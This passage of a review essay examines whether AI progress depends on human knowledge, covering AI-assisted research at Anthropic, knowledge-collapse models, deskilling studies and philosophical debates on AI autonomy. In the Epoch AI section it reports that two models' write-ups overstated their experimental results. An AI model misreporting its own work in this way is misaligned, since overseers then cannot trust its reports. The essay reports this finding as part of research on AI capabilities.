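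Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers. It picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed a model everything up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the two choices. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, these scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers overall, and the improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

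Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for a wider check. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of this acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

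The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, he points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when they began to use reasoning, and that nobody credited AI assistants for it. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, so it might be the same one-time gain arriving later. His explanation fits the public scores well, but METR also saw internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would rule his explanation out.

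In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the need for human researchers more directly by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores don't show what they could have invented without it.

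This was a single task, and newer models have since overtaken both of the models that took the fair version. But it shows that in autumn 2026 a model could be very good at running experiments and still miss an idea that people had recently come up with. Pachocki thinks this could change soon, and that there could conceivably be many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027.

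For now, a decline in the skill of human AI researchers would probably slow progress even if the whole web remained available for training. This is a form of supply dependence, but it concerns a small profession whose work AI companies are trying to automate. Automating that work would not remove the need for new facts. An artificial researcher might find a way for models to learn ten times as much from the same archive, but they would still need new data to learn next year's election results.

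## Whether the use of AI erodes the human knowledge it draws on

Developers still need people to report new facts, settle disputed questions and invent training methods. Simons warns that if using AI made people worse at this work, it would hold back AI progress. For that to happen, AI use would have to reduce what people know or share, and that loss would then have to make later AI systems worse. Most of the theory and nearly all of the evidence concern the effect on people.

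### How good advice could reduce shared knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use an economic model to show how AI could reduce what a community knows. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns mostly about her patient, but she also learns a little about medicine that other doctors can use. She is rewarded for helping the patient and gets almost nothing for adding to medical knowledge. If an AI system gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to work through the case, and other doctors lose what she would have learned about medicine.

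In the model, each person has to estimate one number that describes the world and another that describes their own situation. An estimate succeeds if it is within 1 of the true value. Its precision is 1 divided by its variance, so higher precision means a smaller typical error. Let X be the precision of the community's shared estimate of the world. The precision of a person's estimate of their own situation is

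Y = 1/σ² + λe + τ.

Here 1/σ² is what the person knows without any effort, e is the effort they put into learning, λ is how much each unit of effort teaches them, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. If G(X) is the probability that an estimate with precision X succeeds, the person's expected payoff is

A·G(X) + B·G(X)·G(Y) − eᵅ/α.

A is the value of general knowledge alone, B is the extra value of having both kinds of knowledge, and the last term is the cost of effort. Because G(X) multiplies G(Y), perfect advice about one's own situation has no value in a community with no general knowledge.

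Suppose a person who makes no effort has a Y of 1, which gives a 68% chance of success. Effort that adds 3 units of precision raises the chance to 95%. If AI advice has already supplied 3 units, the same effort raises it only from 95% to 99%. The person makes better decisions with the advice than without it, but gains 86% less from the effort.

Shared knowledge passes from one generation to the next according to

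1/X′ = 1/(X + k) + Σ²,

where X′ is the next generation's precision, k is what everyone's learning adds, and Σ² measures how much the world changes in between. If Σ² is 1/8 and X is 4, a k of 4 is just enough to keep X at 4. If k drops to 2, X falls to about 3.4. People then have even less reason to learn, because knowledge of their own situation is less useful without general knowledge, so k drops again.

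Knowledge declines in this model because the world changes and old records no longer describe it, not because people forget things or lose records. The argument therefore applies best to fields such as medicine and finance. In mathematics, where a sound proof stays sound, Σ² would be close to zero and the decline would be very slow.

### When knowledge falls to zero

Whether shared knowledge settles at a lower level or disappears depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1). If it is below 4, better AI advice reduces shared knowledge but leaves some of it. If it is above 4, shared knowledge falls towards zero from any starting point once AI accuracy passes a critical level. Below that level, a community keeps most of its shared knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise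 loses it all.

The threshold is 4 because, when X is already small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling. The threshold is higher if even a little learning adds substantially to public knowledge. In one extension, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 if the public contribution grew only with the square root of effort.

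Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity for any real group. Four is a large value, at which a 10% fall in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about a third. In their appraisal, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (also titled *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*), Kallel and El Louadi (2026) expect the elasticity to vary widely between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the model, likewise calls learning "sticky" in professions with mandatory training.

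Acemoglu and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to help people pool what they learn, which always makes them better off in the model. But a large community has to square its size to double the AI accuracy it can tolerate. The other is to make AI advice less accurate by adding random errors. A government would first ban such advice until shared knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to a fixed accuracy. In the model, the best accuracy for a large community at risk of collapse is more than 80% of the critical level, so this remedy does not require weak AI.

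Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any company would make its own product worse, or that governments could agree on an international limit. They prefer better pooling, as does Fetzer. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, he argues that markets already pay for personal predictions but neglect the work of checking and replicating results, which he wants universities and public agencies to reward. He also suggests that Britain lost much of its skill in the manual trades before AI could have been responsible.

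### People who learn for other reasons

Everyone in the model is alike and learns only for private gain. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include older experts who teach and correct others because they care about their students, their reputation or their field. She compares them to grandmothers. Every human population studied has a large group of women past childbearing age who still work and help raise the young. AI advice would not reduce the experts' effort, because they aren't working for the reward it replaces.

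The mathematics supports part of this objection. A steady contribution of any size keeps X above zero, as Acemoglu and colleagues show for data that AI systems generate. In the example above, suppose everyone else stopped learning and older experts supplied a fortieth of what the community used to contribute. X would settle at about 0.85 instead of 4, and the shared estimate would succeed 64% of the time instead of 95%, which is a serious loss but far from a collapse. But these experts became experts by working through difficult cases when they were young. If their juniors now leave such cases to AI, the supply of older experts may eventually run out too.

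Kallel and El Louadi's best objection is that AI can add to general knowledge directly. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists structures that anyone can use. An AI system could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, which would raise the public value of her effort even if she worked less. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in extensions of their model. They find that better AI advice still reduces shared knowledge if the AI's contribution is a fixed amount, or if its help with pooling knowledge does not grow too fast as the advice improves. They don't examine the case in which AI systems discover more as they become more accurate, which is closer to what happened in mathematics in 2026.

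### Does the AI get worse too?

The model omits the link from human knowledge to AI accuracy that the dependence thesis relies on. Acemoglu and colleagues call human knowledge an input to AI models in their introduction, but in their equations the AI's accuracy, τ, stays the same whatever happens to shared knowledge, X. When X reaches zero, the AI's advice is as accurate as before, but people can't use it. The result supports, under certain conditions, the premise that AI use erodes human knowledge, but it does not show that machine intelligence would decline.

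Kallel and El Louadi describe the model differently. They treat as its most distinctive prediction that the AI's own recommendations become less reliable as shared knowledge shrinks, but this prediction comes from their modified version, not the original.

Adding this link would make the collapse less severe. If τ fell along with X, people would have more reason to learn for themselves than they do when the advice stays accurate, so shared knowledge would be at least as high in every generation as in the original model. This assumes that people notice when the advice gets worse. If they kept trusting it, they would lose accurate advice without going back to learning for themselves.

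*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) includes a similar correction in its model. In the model, people work in pairs and share the result equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI, or do nothing, and people gradually copy whoever is doing best. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but AI output gets worse as more people use it, because developers train later AI models on that output.

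In one illustration by Baumann and colleagues, a person's own work adds 4.5 to the joint product and takes 2 in effort. Using AI takes 1.5 in effort and would also add 4.5 if nobody else used it, but it adds only 3.5 once half the population does. At that point, a user saves 0.5 in effort and makes the product worse by 1. The partner bears half of that loss, so the user's share equals the effort saved and the user has no reason to change. The average payoff drops from 2.5 without AI to 2.25 with it. Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers the average payoff for work that people would do even without it, if the quality of AI's contribution falls steeply enough with use that some people keep doing the work themselves.

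But the other half of the population goes back to human work, which stops the AI from getting any worse. If the quality of AI fell only a fifth as steeply, everybody would use it and the average payoff would rise to 2.6. The outcome therefore depends on the rate of decline, which Baumann and colleagues chose for illustration. The experiments on model collapse suggest that developers can keep this rate low by preserving old data and selecting new data carefully. Baumann and colleagues also assume that people who return to a task can do it as well as before, so their model does not cover the loss of skill.

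### Models with human skill in the loop

A full test of Simons's warning needs a model in which AI use reduces human skill, lower skill produces worse data, and worse data weakens the AI. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* has a diagram with all of these links, but its equation for human skill is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r.

H is human skill, u is how much people rely on AI, r is outside help such as education, and a and b are fixed rates. The AI's capability is not a variable and u stays constant, so in this model human skill is unaffected by whether the AI gets better or worse.

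*Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* also reports a critical level of reliance beyond which the system degenerates, but its equations have no such tipping point. For every u above zero, they have a single balance point, and the system returns to it after any disturbance. As u rises, the balance point moves smoothly towards lower skill and poorer data. The reported threshold is the point where a simulated curve bends most sharply. More reliance leads to worse results in this model only because that effect is built into the equation for H.

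*The enrichment paradox* puts the threshold at an AI capability of about 85% of an expert's. Its model follows human skill H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI:

dH/dt = p(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − qHD.

In the model, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget how to do the tasks they delegate. The less skill they have left, the more slowly they relearn. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations of 100 people, where full skill is 1, average skill stayed above 0.80 while the AI's capability was below 0.80. When the AI's capability reached 0.90, average skill fell to 0.16.

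The collapse at 0.85 appears only when the simulation adds random variation between people, and other plausible settings moved that threshold between 0.82 and 0.92. In the equations alone, people who delegate nothing keep their full skill until the AI equals the best human performance. The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis. By their comparison of test scores, GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96 by April 2025, so if the threshold is right, a collapse should already be under way in fields where people delegate freely. The losses measured so far are much smaller, though they also cover much shorter periods.

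This model also holds AI capability fixed, so it cannot show how a loss of human skill would affect AI. Its most practical result is that, with AI capability at 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their long-run skill from 0.16 to 0.31.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) connects the size and quality of a shared archive, the skill of the AI, the skill of people, and how often people consult the AI in one model. In the model, people and AI both learn from the archive and add to it. Less skilled people there ask the AI more questions, which brings more AI text into the archive.

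Depending on the settings, this system can grow, stagnate, collapse or swing up and down. In the worst case, AI adds to the archive at ten times the human rate, and people learn more from AI answers than from the archive. Human skill, AI skill and archive quality then decline together, as Simons predicts. In a similar case, Nettasinghe and Zhao raised the rate at which the AI learned from its users' feedback from 0.03 to 0.50. The archive still got worse and human skill stopped growing, but the AI's skill kept rising. In a somewhat milder case, a stricter check on what enters the archive also prevented the collapse.

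One training setting can therefore determine whether the AI declines with its users. Nettasinghe and Zhao chose the value of this setting for each scenario. They also assume that the AI learns as much from the feedback of less skilled users as from that of experts, which seems optimistic for difficult subjects.

They fitted only the equation for the archive's growth to real data, using the number of new Wikipedia pages each month. After the release of ChatGPT, the estimated human contribution per active editor fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the coefficient for AI rose from almost zero to 0.96. But they had no count of AI-written pages or of questions to AI, and used Wikipedia's page views as a stand-in for the number of questions. The fit therefore shows that the relation between editors, readers and new pages changed, but not that AI wrote the pages.

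Another feedback loop involves people's beliefs rather than their skills. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that trains on people's beliefs and then influences those beliefs with its answers. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of situations, but some weightings do when it updates more slowly. Systems trained on local or specialist data improved learning in every situation the researchers studied, so replacing many such systems with one general system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

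### What happens to people's skills

People can lose skills, they can all start to produce similar work, or they can stop publishing what they know. Each would affect AI differently, and we can learn little about one from a study of another.

The endoscopy study mentioned earlier is the best-known evidence that experts can lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not randomly assign patients or doctors, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. If AI did cause it, the doctors' skill weakened within a few months.

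Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test, a randomized experiment in mathematics lessons. After four 90-minute sessions, students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Students who had used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI. So the harm depended on whether students still had to solve the problems themselves.

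Two widely reported studies are weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more for a task reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. These are self-reports from one point in time, so they don't show that anyone's ability declined. Checking a reliable tool less often can also be sensible. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found lower connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, and most of them could not quote from their essays afterwards. Kallel and El Louadi warn that this was a small, short laboratory study, and that neuroscientists disagree about whether such brain measurements show impairment.

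People can also learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. When the system broke down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than before it was introduced, which suggests they had learned from it. The assistant had learned from conversations by the company's best agents, so it was passing their knowledge on to their colleagues.

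Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves improved markedly after AI programs overtook the best humans, and players tried more new moves. Professionals must play tournament games without help, so AI analysis helps them only if they learn from it. In terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI advice cannot replace their effort. The doctors in Poland had no such reason to practise without AI.

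None of these studies shows that AI systems got worse because their users lost skill. Lost skill would most likely affect AI through the experts whom developers hire to write and rate training data, who might become worse at judging a model's answers. But developers need few such experts and could choose ones who still practise without AI.

### Better stories that resemble each other

AI can improve individual work while making a group's work less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had used AI rated the five-idea group's stories 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written alone. The less creative writers gained most. But the one-idea group's stories were 10.7% more similar to one another, by a computer measure,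 than stories written without AI.

Each writer therefore had a good reason to use the AI, even though the collection lost variety. Some of the sameness may come from the experiment's design, since all the writers got their ideas from one model and couldn't ask it for more unusual ones. People who use different models, or give them more detailed instructions, might produce more varied stories.

Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* simulates how relying on AI could narrow what a society knows. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones at the edges. People can pay full price to sample from the whole distribution, or less to consult an AI that covers only the middle, and they learn from experience which source serves them better. When the AI was 20% cheaper, people's collective beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from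 the truth as when both sources cost the same.

The exact figure depends on how Peterson set up the simulation, especially on how much the AI leaves out. A model that searches a whole archive might help people find unusual ideas they would never have looked for. The loss also does not have to be permanent in his simulation, since people go back to the full source when they see enough value in what the AI leaves out.

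If writing becomes more alike, models trained on it can become narrower too. Training on an archive of older, more varied text can limit this, but the archive can't supply the unusual new ideas that people would otherwise have had.

### Questions that nobody posts any more

Programmers used to ask one another for help in public on Stack Overflow, and the answers helped others who later had the same problem. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity there by about a quarter within six months of its release. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the ratings of new posts did not change much, which suggests that the site lost more than trivial questions.

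Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. Their model predicts these declines because a person gets an answer whether they ask an AI or ask in public, and only later readers lose the public record.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the discussion may have moved elsewhere rather than ended. A programmer who no longer posts on Stack Overflow may work through the same problem in a company's internal documents or in a conversation with an AI. Counting posts on one site can't distinguish this from a real fall in learning. Kallel and El Louadi propose following many teams that adopt AI at different times, and measuring how much their members still publish and how many stop altogether.

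Where the discussion has gone matters a good deal for the dependence thesis, because an AI company could keep a good supply of new human knowledge even as the shared record shrinks. When a programmer tries a chatbot's suggestion, reports an error and eventually finds a fix, a company that trains on its users' conversations may get much of what Stack Overflow would have received, while the public and rival developers get nothing. But a private conversation often ends once the code works, and no other expert is there to point out that the fix is unsafe.

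AI also adds to the public record. AlphaFold's protein structures and the proofs of 2026 are available to anyone, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave other researchers something new to work on and publish. By contrast, a programmer who gets a private answer to a routine question from an AI usually has no reason to publish anything.

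## Whether dependence on human sources rules out autonomy

Premise 5 of the argument for the dependence thesis is that anything that depends on people the way AI does is not autonomous. Whether this is true depends largely on what "autonomous" means, and the word could mean at least four things.

### Four senses of autonomy

A system might count as autonomous if it did not take its abilities from anyone else. Origin dependence rules out this kind of autonomy by definition, but a system can take an ability from others in more than one way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that converses intelligently only because a large team of researchers wrote its replies in advance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare such retrieval to a student finding a test's answer key online. Blockhead's answers belong to the researchers.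 A student who learned algebra at school also took her ability from others, but when she solves a new equation, the solution is her own. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads, and the new proofs of 2026 put them closer to the student who learned algebra.

Engineers more often use "autonomy" to mean that a system can carry out a whole task without anyone steering it, regardless of where it learned to do the task. Standard dependence rules this out if a person has to judge the results along the way, and supply dependence rules it out if the task requires new human work. A model that proves a theorem using a proof checker needs neither a human judge nor new human work, but one that writes about this morning's election needs somebody to have reported the result.

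A more demanding sense of autonomy is self-direction, in which a system sets its own goals and standards. This sense is closest to the word's Greek roots, which mean "self" and "law". A system that depends on humans for its standards is not autonomous in this sense. AlphaZero chose its own moves, but its designers set the goal of winning.

The last sense of autonomy is self-maintenance, the ability to keep going and improve without help. Supply dependence rules it out, and so does relying on people for electricity, chips and repairs. That reliance falls outside the four kinds of dependence, which all concern human knowledge and judgement. Ceiling dependence would stop a system from improving beyond its sources, but it is otherwise compatible with autonomy, just as a carpenter who never surpasses his master can still run his own workshop.

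### The case that models are not agents at all

Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents in any interesting sense, and compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which anyone can use without knowing how the product is made. A large model also compresses a huge body of writing into a form that people can consult and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, on this view, interacting indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants through what they wrote. People often talk about markets and states as if they had intentions. Farrell and colleagues consider the chatbot's personality a similar fiction, and place it in a tradition of invented characters that includes Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

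Farrell and colleagues argue that such technologies are useful only because people have abilities the technologies lack. People can perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all this, but in March 2025 they judged that every existing system was very far from it.

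Shalizi, one of the four authors, is blunter on his own blog. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) compares fear of uncontrollable language models to nightmares about card catalogs going feral. He thinks a language model lacks even the kind of goal that a thermostat has. He argues that telling it to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), he and Farrell still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

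The view that models are a cultural technology is a good account of where their knowledge comes from, but a model could also be an agent. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the view that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, and they warn against arguments that something is "just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player.

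Farrell and colleagues base the "just" on the claim that models simply sample from patterns in human text. That describes pretraining well, but it is less accurate after reinforcement learning against a verifier, which rewards a program for passing its tests whether or not people tend to write such programs. Shalizi himself notes that developers can train a model towards a distribution different from its training text's, and he thinks the possibilities are huge. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that because a model first learned to predict tokens, that is all it can do.

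The catalog comparison also fits the systems of 2026 less well than it fitted earlier chatbots. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its plan is acting on something outside itself and revising its view of it. The revision usually lasts only as long as the task, because the agent's parameters stay the same. AI systems have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many published works took for granted, and a card catalog cannot refute what its books assume. Of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues list, setting new goals has the least evidence in machines.

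### Three conditions for agency

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) offer a more precise test. Drawing on embodied theories of mind, which hold that minds arise from a living body's interactions with its surroundings, they require an agent to have individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It has individuality because it separates itself from its environment by continually making its own membrane and molecular machinery. It has normativity because it will die if this process stops, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, whatever anyone else wants. It has interactional asymmetry because it changes its own movements to reach the sugar, and so is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, by contrast, the patient may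 benefit but has not acted.

Barandiaran and Almendros think agency can rest on habits as well as metabolism, because a person's habits also form a network that sustains itself through what she does. For example, someone who sees herself as a philosopher works on her arguments, and this work keeps her a philosopher and gives her standards for the next argument.

They conclude that language models fail on individuality, because people build and maintain the models and using a finished model doesn't change its parameters. The models also fail on normativity, because developers chose the loss function that defined success in training, so nothing is at stake for the model itself. They partly fail on interactional asymmetry, because a model does nothing until prompted.

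The first version of the paper covered the chatbots of 2024. A 2025 revision adds agents that keep notes, make plans, check their own work, use tools and share tasks with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros think these abilities bring a model closer to interactional asymmetry. But they found it too early to say whether such systems could even behave as if they were genuine agents, because the systems scored far below people on tests of agents' work.

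That question has a clearer answer now. In the Anthropic project described earlier, Claude agents designed every experiment, and an internal model found the core of the new 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. A person's request starts such a run, and the system then decides what happens next. An employee may also write a report only because her manager asked for one. Barandiaran and Almendros also argued that a model never realizes its mistakes unless prompted. This is weaker evidence against autonomy now that agents can read the results of their own actions and reinforcement learning has made them better at recovering from errors.

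Reinforcement learning also weakens part of the case against individuality. AlphaZero's parameters come largely from its own play, and a language model's attempts at a problem help determine how training changes it. A system can therefore be shaped by its own activity, at least until its developers release it. But none of these systems makes or repairs the machine it runs on. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the stored parameters, one running copy, or that copy together with its notes.

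The argument that AI agents lack normativity has changed least. An agent can detect that a test has failed, but the failure does not threaten the agent as starvation threatens a bacterium, and someone else usually chose the test. On this theory, the agents of 2026 still lack autonomy.

But they fail because nothing is at stake for them, not because of their human sources. A robot that had learned everything from its own experiments would also fail if nothing were at stake for it. The bacterium passes even though it inherited its entire design from its ancestors. So the theory supports the conclusion that current AI is not autonomous, but it doesn't support premise 5.

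Other philosophers require less for agency. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Patrick Butlin that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Butlin requires more for a system to have desires, including a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, and most of these systems fall short because designers specify their goals. Barandiaran and Almendros would disagree with Butlin about whether these systems are agents, but all three see a shortcoming in where the systems' goals come from.

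### Borrowed words and borrowed goals

Another argument is that a model cannot think for itself because even the meaning of its words comes from people. The philosopher John Searle contrasted a person's thirst with the French sentence for "I am very thirsty". The thirst is about drinking, no matter what language the person speaks, but the sentence's meaning is derived, because it comes only from how French speakers use it. Many philosophers think that everything a language model writes has only derived meaning, and some, such as Emma Borg, doubt that such a system can understand or think.

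Cappelen and Dever reply that much of what people think has a derived meaning too. They imagine a woman, Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She could not have had this thought before she learned the words, which physicists had already given their meaning. Even what she sees depends on something outside her, because evolution selected her visual system to represent certain things. If an outside source of meaning prevented a system from having beliefs, Alex would have hardly any.

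This shows that borrowed meaning doesn't prevent thought, but not that language models think. A critic could say that Alex intends to use "quark" as physicists do, and doubt that a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner discuss a difficulty for this critic. Language models can introduce new names, such as names for the parts of a picture they have just made out of keyboard characters, and no earlier text gave those names their meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who developed a version of the derived-meaning view, respond that models may have intentions if that is the most workable explanation of what they do.

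Borrowing the meanings of words from humans affects autonomy in the same way as any other dependence on origins. Mathematicians inherited the word "prime" and have used it to prove many things that its first users did not know.

Cappelen and Dever answer a similar objection about goals, that a model's goal of answering questions helpfully belongs to the developers who trained it to do so. They reply that a child's love of music can be her own even if her parents encouraged it. Models can also choose some goals for themselves. If asked to play on from a chess position and to decide whether to try to win or lose, ChatGPT can pick one and play accordingly. It chooses only because someone asked, but Cappelen and Dever point out that people rarely have a separate reason for wanting what they want.

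They also report that Claude, when asked what it wanted, listed things like understanding its users and correcting its mistakes. This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing and then rewarded for being helpful would probably produce such a list whether or not it wanted anything.

The comparison with children is better, but children grow up and can then reject their parents' goals. Their parents can't raise them again, whereas developers, who train models to follow principles that people wrote, can retrain a model that departs from them. Current models therefore have little self-direction partly because developers don't want them to have more. That tells us little about whether a system that learned from people could direct itself if developers let it.

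### What people inherit

The most serious objection to premise 5 is that people also get most of their abilities from others. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, use number words as an example. Very few people could invent a way of counting, but children learn one easily along with the rest of their language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that counts. Lupyan and colleagues accept that the intelligence of language models rests on the work of countless human minds, and say that our own intelligence does too.

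Tomasello, whose work Simons uses to argue that machine intelligence is social in origin, compares human culture to a ratchet. Each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and can add improvements, which the next generation then learns. No one could get very far by starting from the beginning.

Populations can also lose skills they have accumulated. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost valuable skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later. The Tasmanians probably also lost the ability to make warm fitted clothing. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians'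 whole toolkit had about 24 items, while people across the strait had most of these and hundreds more.

Henrich's explanation is that too few people were left to learn from. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average skill changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

N is the number of people who learn from one another. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, which is large for skills that are hard to imitate. β measures how much the copies vary. A few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or a good idea, and the next generation can copy them. The natural logarithm of N appears because the best of many varied attempts is likely to be further above average than the best of a few. The 0.577 appears because the curve Henrich chose to describe the copies puts their average slightly above the most typical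 result.

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. With 4,000 learners, the change is −8 + 0.577 + 8.294, so average skill rises by about 0.9 in each generation. With 1,000 learners, it falls by about 0.5. It holds steady with about 1,700. For an easier skill with an α of 5, average skill would rise even with 1,000 learners. This fits the archaeological record, in which stone tools became slightly better while more complicated technology disappeared. Henrich (2006) later explained that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge.

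Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the explanation. The result depends on everyone copying the best person. If people copy whatever is most common, or only their own parents, population size and skill are no longer linked, and if they copy at random, the link holds only for some population sizes. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had shown that mixing in some learning from parents slows the change without altering the break-even point, but his model still requires people to copy the best person some of the time.

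Vaesen and colleagues also object that the model equates complex skills with skills that are hard to copy, and that other definitions of complexity give different results. People who are losing a skill could practise more, or might accept a smaller catch from their nets rather than switch to something simpler. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Defenders of the model reply that other research links larger populations to faster innovation, so the matter is not settled.

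The objection to premise 5 holds even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania, because it depends only on the much safer claim that nobody could work out on their own most of what they know. If getting one's abilities from others rules out autonomy, then no person has ever been autonomous, and autonomy doesn't distinguish people from machines.

The people of Tasmania inherited their first tools, languages and customs from the mainland, then lost contact with it and may have lost skills as a result. Yet for some 10,000 years they fed themselves, brought up their children and settled their own affairs. A community can therefore remain autonomous even if it declines after losing contact with its sources, so evidence that AI would get worse without people would not by itself show that AI lacks autonomy.

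### What a community of machines would have to do

A defender of premise 5 can reply that the Tasmanians were autonomous because they renewed their own knowledge and norms. An individual depends on a community, but the human community as a whole has no outside teacher. Shalizi quotes the historian Jacques Barzun making a similar point. Barzun distinguished living intelligence from "intellect", the stock of knowledge and conventions, such as the alphabet, that intelligence leaves behind. Millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet can learn it, but if the whole stock were destroyed, only those with intelligence could rebuild it. Shalizi thinks large models give people access to intellect but not to intelligence.

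This reply is fair, but it changes the comparison. If a person's community counts towards her autonomy, the machine equivalent is a community of AI systems. The question is then whether that community could maintain and extend its knowledge without people, regardless of where the knowledge first came from.

A community of AI systems could preserve its skills with little trouble, because a computer can copy an AI's parameters exactly. In Henrich's model, this means α and β are both zero, so average skill never falls, however small the community. But it never rises either, because progress in the model comes from copies that happen to be better than the original.

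AI systems can get this variation by making many different attempts at a problem, as they do in reinforcement learning, but they then need a way to find the best one. Vaesen and colleagues doubt that people in small societies reliably copied the best performer. A computer can come close to doing so with a proof checker or a set of tests. If systems kept their old skills and adopted only changes that passed, even a small community of them could improve. Where no such check exists, such as when deciding which theory deserves more work, Henrich's assumption that learners copy the best performer is as doubtful for machines as it is for people.

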